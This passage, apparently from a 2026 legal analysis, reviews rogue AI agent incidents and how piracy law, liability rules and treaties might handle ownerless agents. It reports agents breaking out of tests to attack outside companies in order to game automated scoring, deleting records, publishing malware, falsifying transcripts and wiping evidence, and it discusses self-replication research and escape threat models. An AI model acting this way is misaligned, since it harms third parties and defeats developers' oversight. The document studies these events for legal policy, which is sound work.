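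OpenAI let outside researchers from METR, a group that tests AI systems, examine what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had made contact with one another, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked. In their recorded reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their assigned task.

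The investigation had limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report, though they say the report notes any important removal. There was so much material that they used AI tools, which they call "often-unreliable", to read most of it. The numbers are therefore estimates, but nobody disputes that the agents were OpenAI's.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed four cases between July and September that arose in tests built by an outside firm. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a set-up error had left it connected. In one case, the model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that fifteen outside systems installed.

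Anthropic at first described these cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After a longer inquiry, it concluded that the models had misread plain evidence to the contrary and had been reckless. When its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the targets were real, the model usually continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the task. Anthropic was judging its own product, but METR has since agreed to investigate independently.

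Meta and Google made similar disclosures. According to AP's *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026), Meta said a "misconfiguration" during testing had let a model reach the internet and hack another company.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, had its own incident in August. Fortune (2026) reports that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then wiped the evidence. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* adds that the agents being tested tried to trick people into putting malware into an open-source software project. Because AISI is part of the British government, a foreign victim could probably treat these as Britain's own acts, without having to show that Britain failed to exercise due diligence.

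Some critics object to the word "rogue". Higgins (2026) argues in *There are no “rogue” AI agents* that it lets companies avoid responsibility. He was writing about OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had accessed Australian and American government databases, and he saw no sign that the company had barred them from doing so. He is right about responsibility, since a company answers for the agents it runs, whether the fault lies in its instructions or in the model. But METR's findings are evidence against the further claim that agents only do what people tell them, because no one at OpenAI had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face.

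Nobody has a reliable count of incidents involving autonomous AI agents. *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 2026) cites a database kept in Vienna that had recorded 30 since 2022. That figure must either be an undercount or group many events together, because OpenAI alone has disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms.

### Breaking in, breaking out and full escape

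In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) distinguishes breaking in, where an AI system gets into someone else's computers, from breaking out, where it leaves the environment meant to contain it. Both have happened. He considers full escape, where a model gets away from its developer altogether, still hypothetical "but perhaps nearby".

The Hugging Face agents broke out of their test environment and into other computer systems, but they did not escape in this sense. They kept running as part of OpenAI's test, and METR describes the attack winding down after many of their runs ended on 12 July. If they had copied their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to computers elsewhere, ending the test would not have stopped them.

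Researchers have been measuring how close models are to doing this. In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at AISI published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks based on four abilities that a self-copying agent would need:

- obtaining money and other resources;
- getting a copy of its own weights out;
- installing that copy on new computers;
- keeping it running there for a long time.

AISI tested five leading models and found no credible threat at that time, although they managed many of the component tasks and were improving rapidly. The models dealt well with companies that rent out computing power, but struggled to install themselves and stay running. AISI cautioned that a model that passed every component task might still fail to combine them.

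In 2026 the research group Palisade tested whether AI agents could copy themselves to other machines in one continuous process. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that the agents hacked vulnerable machines, copied their own weights onto them and launched working replicas that could continue the attack. Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes a warning that "we're rapidly approaching the point" where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. Other experts told Live Science they worried more about criminals automating known hacking techniques.

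Palisade's result removes one reason to doubt that an agent could escape, but others remain. An agent can copy only weights that it can reach, and developers keep the weights of their strongest models on guarded servers. The first escape is more likely to involve an open-weight model, because anyone can download one. The copy would need powerful chips to run, and the owner of those chips would want to find and remove it. It is uncertain how quickly owners would notice, since OpenAI took a long time to detect what its own agents were doing.

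News coverage since the summer has treated AI escape as still to come. In September, Perrigo (2026) wrote in *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species* that the Hugging Face attack suggested an escape "could be on the horizon". At the end of October, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that Anthropic had warned self-replicating AI would arrive soon, but thought the threat less novel than it seems. Computer worms have spread beyond their authors' control since the 1980s, but unlike a worm, which repeats what its author wrote, an AI agent can change its approach when defenders block it.

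### Criminals who use AI

Deliberate crime with AI is much better documented than escape by AI agents. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind them included suspected state spies, extortion gangs, spyware vendors and lone activists. In most of the hacking operations, AI agents did the work themselves or directed other agents, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

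One operation matches public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to the Russian state. It targeted more than twenty organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products could detect the group's malware and rebuilt the malware if it was detected. Other cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. One of these suspected affiliates broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

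Anthropic can observe only its own service, and it chose these cases because they were notable, so they do not show how common such crime is. In an earlier study with a broader sample, Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that 67.3% of these accounts had used AI to write malware. The sample includes only users Anthropic caught, and more careful users may have behaved differently.

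For international law, the most important finding in the September report may be that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. Investigators used to suspect a government when an operation needed many skilled people. Anthropic now finds an activist with stolen access keys running campaigns against many victims, just as a state espionage operator does. A victim state will therefore find it harder to argue that only another government could have carried out an attack. That state may have to rely more on due diligence, which does not depend on who the attackers are.

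Banning accounts also works only when a company runs the model. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer has no account to close, but they are still a principal, and an ordinary criminal suspect if the police can identify them. Furze (2026), in *Rogue AI*, mentions a government in the Asia-Pacific region that lost 2,500 personnel records to a swarm of open-source agents.

### Whom a court can hold responsible

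National courts have so far dealt with AI agents by looking for the person or company behind them. In 2025 California passed a law for civil cases over harm allegedly caused by AI. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, it bars defendants who developed, modified or used the AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Suppose a company's agent deletes a hospital's records. The company cannot escape liability by proving that no employee told the agent to do it. It can still argue that the agent did not cause the damage, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that the hospital's own carelessness contributed. The statute could matter for an escaped agent too, because the victim could sue the original developer even if nobody controls the agent any longer. The developer's best defence would be that the escape was unforeseeable, which gets harder to argue as the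 industry discloses more incidents.

Contract law also assumes that an agent acts for someone. Under an American statute from 2000, a contract made by a computer program can be valid so long as the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". A business that sold computing time to an ownerless agent would have no such person to sue for an unpaid bill, though this might not matter to the business if the agent paid in advance.

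Criminal law is harder to apply, since prosecutors usually have to prove what a person intended. In Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, President Trump told the Justice Department to prioritize AI-enabled hacking, including the use of agents to access data unlawfully for a criminal or unlawful purpose. That description fits the ShinyHunters affiliates well but fits OpenAI and Anthropic poorly, because the companies were testing their own models and had tried, with poor results, to contain them.

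Some legal experts told AP that any criminal investigation of the companies would face an extremely high burden. The agents had acted autonomously, and there was no evidence that anyone had designed them to hack other networks. By late September the FBI had announced no investigation. Its director, Kash Patel, told Congress that people who create such models to commit a crime should be pursued, but that people who lawfully created something that a criminal then altered should not be punished.

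The opposing argument is that the developers were careless. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared them to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked, not wanting the tiger to hurt anyone but knowing that it could. On this view, a company's responsibility depends on what it knew about its models and which precautions it took. Mawson reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has subpoenaed OpenAI and believes that developers who fail to prevent cyberattacks by their models "can and should be held legally accountable".

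Carelessness is a common basis for a civil claim, but a weak one for a charge under computer crime statutes, which generally punish intentional break-ins. The duty to extradite or prosecute requires a suspect and an offence, so another government could not use it against a developer who was negligent but committed no crime.

### Tracing an agent to a person

None of these rules can be applied until someone works out whose agent was involved. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) splits this problem in two. "Thin" identity ties each thing an AI does to a human principal, much as banks must know which customer is behind a payment. "Thick" identity distinguishes one AI agent from another, so that a court could penalize the one that misbehaved.

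They illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary household in 2030. A man lets his AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist. The man's assistant blames an agent that used its own product name, and no company recognises that agent. Unlike human suspects, who have bodies and usually stay the same people, AI agents can copy themselves, merge and vanish.

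Thin identity was easy to establish in the Hugging Face attack because every agent belonged to OpenAI. Thick identity was harder to establish. The agents chose their own names, and one picked a name to distinguish itself from an earlier agent with the same task. That agent gave hundreds of assignments to others, many of which passed work on. A court that had to punish the responsible agent could choose the organiser, the 700 agents that took part or the model they ran on, but it does not need to choose because OpenAI answers for all of them.

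Even tracing an attack to a company can take time. The agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to the attack the next day and told the public on 21 July. One of Anthropic's four cases dated from January, but the company discovered it only in August, having missed it in its first search of about 141,000 test records. A second search covered roughly 481 million records and found no further cases as serious.

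Both companies were searching their own records. A foreign police force would start with much less information and might not be able to trust what it found. METR estimated that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Criminals also leave false trails. An attacker in the ShinyHunters cases used a stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so the AI provider's records would have pointed first to the key's innocent owner.

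Arbel and colleagues propose making AI agents traceable through a new legal entity, the "A-corp", which AI systems would run but identifiable people would have to own. Everything an A-corp did would carry a secure digital certificate, and a contract or payment without one would have no legal effect. A victim could use the certificate to trace the owners, who could be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. Arbel and colleagues also expect the AI systems running an A-corp to guard its money and computing power from agents with other goals, which over time would make the A-corp a stable unit that responds to fines.

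They accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough, so the proposal needs a legal mandate, and each state would have to decide whether to impose one. The proposal would work best on agents that need the law's help to hold money and make deals, but an escaped agent could steal what it needed. In Anthropic's most serious case, the model used credentials leaked from one outside system to get into another company's database, and a rule about valid contracts would not have stopped it.

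### When nobody can be found

If an agent's principal cannot be traced, a legislature could assign it a new one. Fagan (2026) argues in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* that ordinary property law already has suitable rules. He is mainly worried about tax. An automated newsletter that collects subscriptions and pays its own bills could keep running after all record of its owner was lost, and it could undercut competitors that pay tax. The economist Tyler Cowen has pointed out that people might renounce ownership and keep using the agent's services tax-free. That would give someone a commercial motive to release an agent to act for itself.

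Fagan's answer depends on what investigators can trace:

- **The originator is traceable.** The agent belongs to that person or company under the doctrine of accession, which gives an owner the things closely connected to their property.
- **The originator is untraceable, but the agent runs on a server that one person or company uses exclusively.** It belongs to that user, again by accession.
- **The originator is untraceable and the agent runs in the cloud**, on machines that a large provider rents to many customers. It belongs to whoever first gains decrypted access and takes custody of it, as a wild animal belongs to the hunter who catches it.

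People would want to capture a useful agent. Fagan suggests that governments or charities pay a bounty to whoever captures a harmful one that nobody wants.

Accession suits international law quite well because it gives the state where the server is located a person to tax, sue or regulate. An ownerless agent then becomes a normal enforcement problem. The rule could be harsh on a company that did not know an agent had invaded its server, so a fair version would make the company responsible only once it knew or should have known, much as due diligence does for states.

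First possession is more doubtful. Someone who takes custody of an AI agent, unlike a hunter who catches a fox, may leave many copies running elsewhere. Liability is also a problem. If the new owner became responsible for the agent's earlier harm, few people would want to capture a dangerous one. If the new owner were not responsible, a criminal could release an agent, let it steal, and have a friend lawfully claim both the agent and the proceeds.

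A bounty hunter might also have to break into a cloud company's computers to reach the agent, which is a crime in most countries. If those computers are abroad, even the police may need the other state's consent. A government that wanted to pay for captures would therefore have to license the hunters and limit them to its own territory, or get the cloud company to hand the agent over. Cloud companies are easier to find than agents, and they can usually switch off a customer's machine without owning what runs on it.

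## Would piracy law and universal jurisdiction work against AI agents?

Suppose a company in state B publishes the weights of a capable AI model for anyone to download. A year later, an agent built from those weights is running on rented servers in state A and paying its own bills in cryptocurrency. It breaks into a hospital's computers in state C, locks the patient records and demands a ransom. Nobody knows who launched the agent. That person may be collecting the money, or may have set the agent up for some other job and lost track of it.

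The case is hypothetical, but some agents already pay for their own computing. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes Spore.fun, an experiment begun in 2024 in which agents hold their own wallets, issue digital tokens to raise money and create successor agents.

State C has ample legal grounds for a trial. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) lists several possible links between an AI system's actions and a country's law, including where its servers are, where its developer or deployer is based, and where the people it affects are. A, B and C could therefore all claim jurisdiction. But C has nobody to put on trial, and its police cannot enter a data centre in A. Piracy law seems to offer a way to reach the servers, because it lets any state seize a pirate ship, while universal jurisdiction would let more countries' courts hear the case.

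### The attack and the definition of piracy

| What Article 101 requires | The hospital case | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| An illegal act of violence, detention or depredation | The agent locks records and demands money | Arguably |
| Private ends | Nobody has linked a state to the attack | Probably |
| Crew or passengers who commit the act | There are no people on the attacking side that anyone can identify | Doubtful |
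| A private ship or aircraft | The agent runs on a server in a building | No |
| A target on the high seas or outside any state's jurisdiction | The hospital is in C | No |

Petrig notes in *Autonomous offender ships and international maritime security law* (2021) that "depredation" usually means plunder, pillage or robbery. A court might stretch this meaning to cover extortion, although the agent has taken nothing from the hospital by force. "Private ends" is awkward to apply if it is a test of motive, because the court would need to know what the unknown releaser wanted. The rival reading is easier to apply because it depends only on whether a state authorised the attack.

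An AI agent's attack on a hospital from a server is not piracy under existing law, because the server is not a ship and the hospital is not at sea. Governments could still write a treaty giving every state powers over AI agents similar to those it has over pirates. The treaty's success would depend on whether those powers work when there is no crew to arrest and the attack comes from a state's territory.

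### Attacks with nobody aboard

Houthi forces have used remote-controlled speedboats packed with explosives since early 2017, when one damaged the Saudi frigate Al Madinah and killed two sailors. Petrig examined how the piracy articles apply to such boats and found that they easily count as "ships". The drafters of the 1950s expected the word's meaning to change with technology, and one of them raised the possibility of piracy by flying boats.

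The word "crew" is harder to interpret. It appears next to "passengers", who have to be aboard to travel, and the drafters probably never imagined a ship without people on it. But Article 101 uses "on board" only for the victim's ship, and it would make little sense to let the meaning of "ship" change with technology but not the meaning of "crew".

Petrig's answer depends on whether a state wants to stop and seize the boat or to convict someone. For a seizure, she thinks "crew" can include a remote operator. A warship often cannot tell from a distance whether anyone is aboard, and the law can be less exact about seizing property than about imprisoning people. She considers a conviction based directly on Article 101 a borderline case, because criminal law must tell people clearly what it forbids. She had already argued in *The commission of maritime crimes with unmanned systems* (2020) that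 the flexible interpretation lawyers use to modernise the law of the sea is unsuitable for its provisions on crime.

Petrig limited her conclusion to boats that a person steers. An AI agent that attacks a hospital may have been released months earlier and have nobody steering it. The International Law Commission's provisional text of July 2026 would go further than Petrig, since it covers craft controlled by AI. But under Article 105 a state can arrest only the people aboard a pirate ship. A navy that catches a crewless boat can therefore end the attack and confiscate the boat, but has nobody to prosecute. Similarly, a government could shut down an AI agent without knowing who is to blame, but it could not hold a criminal trial without a suspect.

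### Servers and the missing high seas

Any state may seize a pirate ship on the high seas because no state has sovereignty there, but only A may enforce the law in a data centre on its territory. A's police can enter the data centre, its courts can order the hosting company to disconnect a customer, and A has a duty of due diligence to act once it knows about the attack. If C's investigators broke into the server and deleted the agent, they would be enforcing the law on A's territory without permission. Even searching a foreign server is legally doubtful, and deleting a program is a much greater interference.

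Each copy of an AI agent runs on a machine in a particular country, and that country's authorities can act against it without any new power. But the agent can run in five countries at once and leave any of them that starts to investigate, so in practice no single state is in charge of it, just as no single state was in charge of the sea. This mobility is a good reason for governments to cooperate faster, but a weak one for letting them operate in one another's territory.

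Decentralised computing makes the problem worse but does not change the legal position. Some networks sell computing power from many owners' machines. An agent on such a network can keep its cryptographic keys in a sealed part of a chip, where even its deployer cannot extract them or inspect what the agent is doing. Each machine's owner can still unplug it, and the state where the machine is located can order the owner to do so. But *Agent Inheritance Protocol* points out that such an agent never dies for good, because anyone can revive it by paying its bills after it runs out of money.

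A server on a ship comes closer to a real exception, because on the high seas only the flag state could normally board the ship, though any warship could if the ship had no nationality. Article 109 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, written with offshore "pirate radio" in mind, already lets a state that receives unauthorised broadcasts from a ship on the high seas arrest the broadcasters and seize their equipment. It covers only radio and television for the general public, so it would not apply to an extortion agent, but states could agree to a similar rule for servers.

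Satellites are a more pressing case. China now regularly operates an orbital computing service, and its developers report hundreds of computing jobs for more than 100 users, according to the Lowy Institute's *The cloud is moving into orbit*. In November 2026 the American communications regulator approved a SpaceX plan for a million "orbital compute modules" (Combs, 2026, *US gives SpaceX approval for data centres in space*).

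No state owns outer space, but under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers a satellite has jurisdiction over it. Legal Theory Blog's *Ali on Mega-Constellations and Orbital Data Centres* (2026) presents a paper by Muhammad Rabeet Ali, who warns of "orbital regulatory arbitrage", in which the choice of registry would determine which law governs the world's data. This danger resembles that of flags of convenience at sea. Ali proposes that a state should need a genuine link with a satellite before registering it. An agent in orbit would still depend on an operator and ground stations, so some government on Earth could order it cut off.

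### Putting an agent on trial

Universal jurisdiction would add little to C's powers, because C can already try anyone responsible for an attack on its own hospital. It would matter if the releaser were found in a fourth state with no link to the attack. Even then, states would first have to agree to it by treaty, since extortion is not one of the grave crimes that customary law lets every state try.

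If a court could not find whoever released an AI agent, it would struggle to try the agent instead. Courts try persons, and Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, found that AI systems count as objects wherever their legal status has been settled. Most serious crimes also require proof of a guilty mind, and Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, argues that an AI agent cannot have one under current law.

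Arrest is also a problem. A's police can seize the server, but if the agent has left a copy in another country, that copy can continue the extortion. Krook adds that punishment has no clear target. If a court bans one running copy, someone can start another, but banning the whole model also punishes every copy that has done nothing wrong. In the hospital case, people all over the world may be using B's published weights for harmless work.

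Maritime law has long let courts proceed against a ship itself when its owner is out of reach. A court can arrest the ship and, if nobody appears to defend it and pay the claim, have it sold. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* uses this as a model for ownerless AI agents, suggesting that a court might seize their funds and "arrest" their core software.

Alexander and colleagues deny that such cases turn a thing into a person. In *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), the court decided who was entitled to the wine, and nobody thought the casks were responsible for anything. Such cases give a court power over property and bind everyone with an interest in it. If A had a similar procedure for software, its judges could confiscate the agent's wallet and order its files deleted without deciding whether the agent was a person.

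However, the procedure would be less useful against an agent than against a ship. There is only one of each ship, and it is usually worth enough to pay some of the victims. A copy of free software is worth nothing. The money in the agent's wallet may also be impossible to recover if nobody can extract the keys from the chip, so the hospital could win its case and collect nothing.

### Should an AI be a subject of law?

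A subject of law can have its own rights and duties, while an object can only belong to a subject. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* treats legal personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that legislators can assign separately. For example, they could make an AI agent liable for damage without giving it a vote or first deciding whether it is conscious.

Arbel and colleagues argue that penalties for humans alone will not be enough, because AI agents make many decisions that no person reviews. Almost any goal requires money and computing power, so the law could influence an agent by threatening to take these away. They reject the criticism that this treats software as if it had feelings, because the threat works if the agent behaves as though it has a goal, whether or not it fears anything.

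New Californian and New York laws already refer to AI models engaging in conduct that would be extortion or theft if a human did it, as Kolt (2026) notes in *Superintelligence and Law*. Kolt regards AI agents as subjects of law in practice, since their actions either comply with the law or break it. But these statutes put duties on developers, so they do not make the AI a defendant.

Alexander and colleagues distinguish two kinds of legal person. Companies are persons because the law creates them, and the law can dissolve them. Human beings are persons because of what they are, and the law cannot take away their basic rights. Neither status suits the agent in the hospital case. A company depends on people who have rights and duties in connection with it, and this agent has no such people. Recognizing the agent as a person of the human kind would give it rights to life and due process, which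 could make it harder to shut down.

They conclude that today's AI systems should remain objects, but tentatively favour giving some future systems with sufficiently human-like abilities the kind of status humans have. They are concerned about the coherence of the law, because they expect judgments to become contradictory if courts keep treating systems that act more and more like people as mere things.

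The argument from incentives is the best reason to change the law now, but it applies mainly to agents whose property a court can reach. An agent that makes its money by extortion would keep it hidden, so it would have little to lose from a court order. Arbel and colleagues' own proposal, the A-corp, also depends on identifiable human owners.

### The people around the agent

Krook considers a scenario much like the hospital case, in which the user behind a criminal agent escapes prosecution because nobody can identify him. The agent cannot stand trial. The developer is unlikely to be liable, since without the user's instructions nobody can prove whether the agent disobeyed them. Only the people who helped the agent remain as possible defendants. Across five scenarios with four parties each, Krook finds clear criminal liability in only one of the twenty outcomes. In ten, liability depends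 on knowledge, intent or negligence, and in nine he finds none.

AI agents can find human helpers through online job platforms. One platform, RentAHuman, was made for this, and in February 2026 it carried a listing for someone to bring a cold Pepsi to a man in Barcelona. The hospital's attacker might hire a courier to collect a SIM card and a freelancer to telephone the hospital with the ransom demand. In English law the courier is probably an "innocent agent", someone used to commit a crime without knowing it. The freelancer knows about the extortion and could be convicted. A helper who suspects a crime and deliberately avoids asking may also be guilty.

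English law normally blames the person who used an innocent helper to commit a crime. If the agent planned the extortion without instructions, there is no such person. Krook warns that the police will then have a strong incentive to blame the helper, who may be the only human they can identify. A new offence should therefore require proof that the helper knew what the work was for, or deliberately avoided finding out.

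The case against the person who released the agent is easy if investigators find him and can prove that he told it to extort money. If he was only careless, Krook suggests a law modelled on Britain's Animals Act 1971, which makes the keeper of a dangerous animal liable for the harm it does even without proof of fault. Krook accepts that this might not cover an agent that had never behaved dangerously before.

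Krook also favours strict liability for developers whose agents pose serious risks to society, and compares them with chemical manufacturers. This would be harsh on the company in B, which cannot recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded, although it knew this when it chose to publish. A negligence rule seems fairer. Under that rule, a court would examine what tests and safeguards the company used before publication.

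The hosting company in A is the easiest party to find. Renting out a server isn't wrong, but the company is at fault if it keeps the agent running after receiving good evidence of the attack. Arbel and colleagues would go further and make businesses jointly liable if they fail to check whose agent they are dealing with, because many would otherwise prefer not to know. Piracy law has a comparable rule for people who intentionally help pirates.

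These people can be arrested, so universal jurisdiction is more useful against them than against the agent. A treaty could make it a crime to release an agent for extortion, or to knowingly host or work for one, and let every party try offenders. The owner of a hosting company who ignored the hospital's warnings could then be arrested while travelling in a country with no link to the attack. States seldom pay to try crimes that harmed someone else, so the treaty would probably also need to oblige them to extradite or prosecute suspects.

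### A stateless-ship rule for agents

When a warship boards a ship with no nationality, no flag state is entitled to object. Governments could apply the same idea to AI agents by requiring every agent that deals with the public to have a registered principal. If an agent had no registered principal, no customer could complain when a hosting company or the police shut it down.

The registry that Arbel and colleagues propose could support such a rule, though they do not make the comparison with ships. An agent would present a digital credential to a business, which would check it against the public registry in a fraction of a second. Web browsers already check websites' certificates in a similar way billions of times a day. Banks and payment companies would turn away agents without a valid credential, so an escaped agent would struggle to buy computing power. Arbel and colleagues compare stolen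 model weights without resources to "DNA in a test tube".

In the hospital case, the company in A would have to ask for a credential before renting out a server. If the agent had used a false one, the company could disconnect the agent as soon as it learned of the fraud, without fearing a lawsuit from the customer. The rule's main advantage is speed, because the police would not have to find the owner first, which may take months.

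But the rule would not let C act against the agent directly. The agent has no rights of its own and has been protected so far by the rights of others, including the customer's contract, the hosting company's ownership of the machine and A's sovereignty over its territory. Registration could remove the customer's claim without affecting the others. A stateless ship on the high seas is different mainly because it is in no state's territory.

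A treaty on agents could avoid a dispute like the one over which states may try the people aboard a stateless ship. It could make the lack of a principal a ground only for shutting the agent down. Prosecutors would still need one of the usual grounds of jurisdiction, or a treaty offence, to try the people involved.

A registry would not stop an agent that steals the computing power it needs. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that preventing an unregistered agent from taking over a device is a task for network security. They also want registration to be compulsory from the start, because an agent that registers late has no record of who authorised its earlier actions.

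A strict rule would also catch harmless agents, such as a student's experiment or a shop's AI assistant whose registration has lapsed. Unless an agent is doing damage, its operator should get a warning and some time to register. The hosting company should also keep a copy of any agent it shuts down. The copy might contain the only evidence of who released the agent, and the company could return it to an owner who proved the shutdown was a mistake.

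### If any state could shut an agent down

A bolder treaty could let any state disable an unregistered agent wherever it was running. C's specialists could then delete the hospital's attacker within hours, even if A refused to respond. The hospital would have good reason to want this, especially if patients were in danger.

Piracy law allows something similar only within narrow limits. Petrig quotes the legal scholar Oxman as saying that its purpose is to create "just enough universal jurisdiction" to deal with murder and mayhem on the high seas without threatening freedom of navigation. Seizures take place outside every state's territory, and only clearly marked ships and aircraft make them, so anyone nearby can see what they are doing.

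A right to enter foreign servers would have none of these limits. A government that wanted to spy on A could claim that it was looking for an unregistered agent, and A would find it hard to disprove. The state that wanted to act would be judging its own case, as it does when it claims that a neighbour is "unwilling or unable" to stop an attack. Honest mistakes would also be common, since one machine in a cloud data centre may serve many customers. In deleting the agent, C could also shut down a clinic's appointment system. Criminals might use stolen credentials to direct the operation at someone innocent. The operation might also achieve very little if the agent had copies elsewhere.

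Compensation might discourage careless operations. If the Article 106 rule on seizures without adequate grounds applied to servers, C would have to pay A for a seizure based on poor evidence. But if C had good evidence that turned out to be wrong, the clinic would get nothing. Article 110, on boarding suspicious ships, is a better model because it requires compensation for the owner of an innocent ship even if there were reasonable grounds for suspicion.

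Either rule would be harder to apply to computers. A shipowner knows which navy stopped his ship, but the clinic may never learn who broke into its server, or even that anyone did. States would therefore have to announce each operation to A at the time and keep a record of what they changed. The losses could also be spread among customers in a dozen countries, each of which would have to prove what it had lost. If C denied responsibility, A could take it to an international court only if C had agreed to that court's jurisdiction. A rich government might treat the payments as the price of access to foreign networks, and no payment would help a patient who missed treatment.

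A compensation rule therefore would not make it safe to give states a general right to act, but it could make cooperation by consent fairer. Country A could give foreign specialists permission for six months to disable agents on its territory under the supervision of its own officials, just as Somalia's government agreed to let foreign navies into its waters. This might suit a country with many data centres and few investigators. If the specialists disabled the wrong machine, A would know which government owed compensation.

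## What a Resolution 1540 for AI agents would have to contain

A treaty on AI agents would bind only the states that joined it, and an agent could keep running in a state that didn't. The Security Council can bind all 193 UN members, as it did with Resolution 1540. Several authors have since proposed AI rules based on nonproliferation law, which aims to stop the spread of weapons. Some want to extend Resolution 1540 to AI, and others would create a new duty. None of them wrote mainly about agents that nobody owns.

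### Extending the weapons resolution

Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, wants the Security Council to widen Resolution 1540 to expressly cover AI's effect on the making and spread of weapons. Punzi argues that the resolution covers an AI system only as a "means of delivery", and only if someone designed it specially to carry one of the weapons. Technology with both peaceful and harmful uses seems to fall outside the resolution. The gap is probably narrower, because the resolution's "related materials" can include such technology if it is on a control list. A government could therefore add an AI model to its national list if its officials could describe it precisely enough.

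Kim, in *Artificial Intelligence*, explains why AI exports are difficult to control. Officials deciding on an export licence usually consider the item, its destination, its declared use and the buyer. In 2020 the United States tried to control certain software for analysing satellite images, and its description included a "Deep Convolutional Neural Network". Companies such as ride-hailing services objected that this merely described a widely used technique for classifying images. The declared use is also a poor guide, since a buyer can retrain a model for another purpose. In one study, researchers needed only a set of infrared images to adapt a daytime surveillance system to work at night. The destination also matters less, because people can email software and buyers can rent computing power abroad.

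That leaves the buyer's identity, and governments agree about few buyers apart from well-known terrorist groups. Kim fears that licensing decisions would come to depend on relations with the buyer's country, so that states would end up using a resolution about non-state actors against rival states.

Nicolini, in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, thinks the existing text cannot be read to cover AI, so the Council would have to either amend Resolution 1540 or pass a new resolution on emerging technologies. An amendment would build on obligations that states already understand but might stretch the resolution too far. A new resolution would fit the subject better but could take years to negotiate. The two options are closer in difficulty than they look, since either needs a new Council decision, with nine votes and no veto. Once the permanent members wanted a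 resolution, they took about five months to agree on the original text.

The choice matters more for what the rule would cover. An extended weapons resolution could help against a group that uses AI to design a nerve agent, but it would not cover an AI agent that locks a hospital's records, because that attack involves no nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. Policing ownerless agents therefore requires a separate duty on states.

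### New duties on chips, weights and training

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose new duties, but with other targets in mind. They want to keep dangerous AI away from "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states. That is wider than the definition of a non-state actor in Resolution 1540. Their plan has three parts:

- **Computing.** Governments would treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences and would record every transfer, and inspectors would check that the chips were where the records put them. A chip could also estimate its own location, to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and switch itself off in the wrong country.
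- **Information.** Companies would protect their model weights well enough to stop terrorists and disloyal employees, though not the best foreign intelligence services. States would agree to prohibit the publication of weights for any model as capable as an expert virologist.
- **Safeguards in the models.** Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests and would check the identity of customers who need sensitive abilities. Governments would test these safeguards.

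Most of these controls would work through national licensing and liability rules, and only the limit on publishing weights clearly calls for an international agreement. The controls would affect ownerless agents indirectly. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues describe chips that need regular permission from their supplier to keep working. If the supplier refused permission, an agent running on such a chip would stop, whoever had launched it.

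Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that fears superintelligence built with today's methods would cause human extinction. Their fifteen-article draft treaty would put the United States and China in charge of a coalition open to other states. The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

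Like Resolution 1540, the treaty reaches private developers by making each state responsible for everyone in its jurisdiction. Governments would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations, and American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve runs above 10²². Any cluster with more computing power than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Each government would also give an agency the power to penalise forbidden research.

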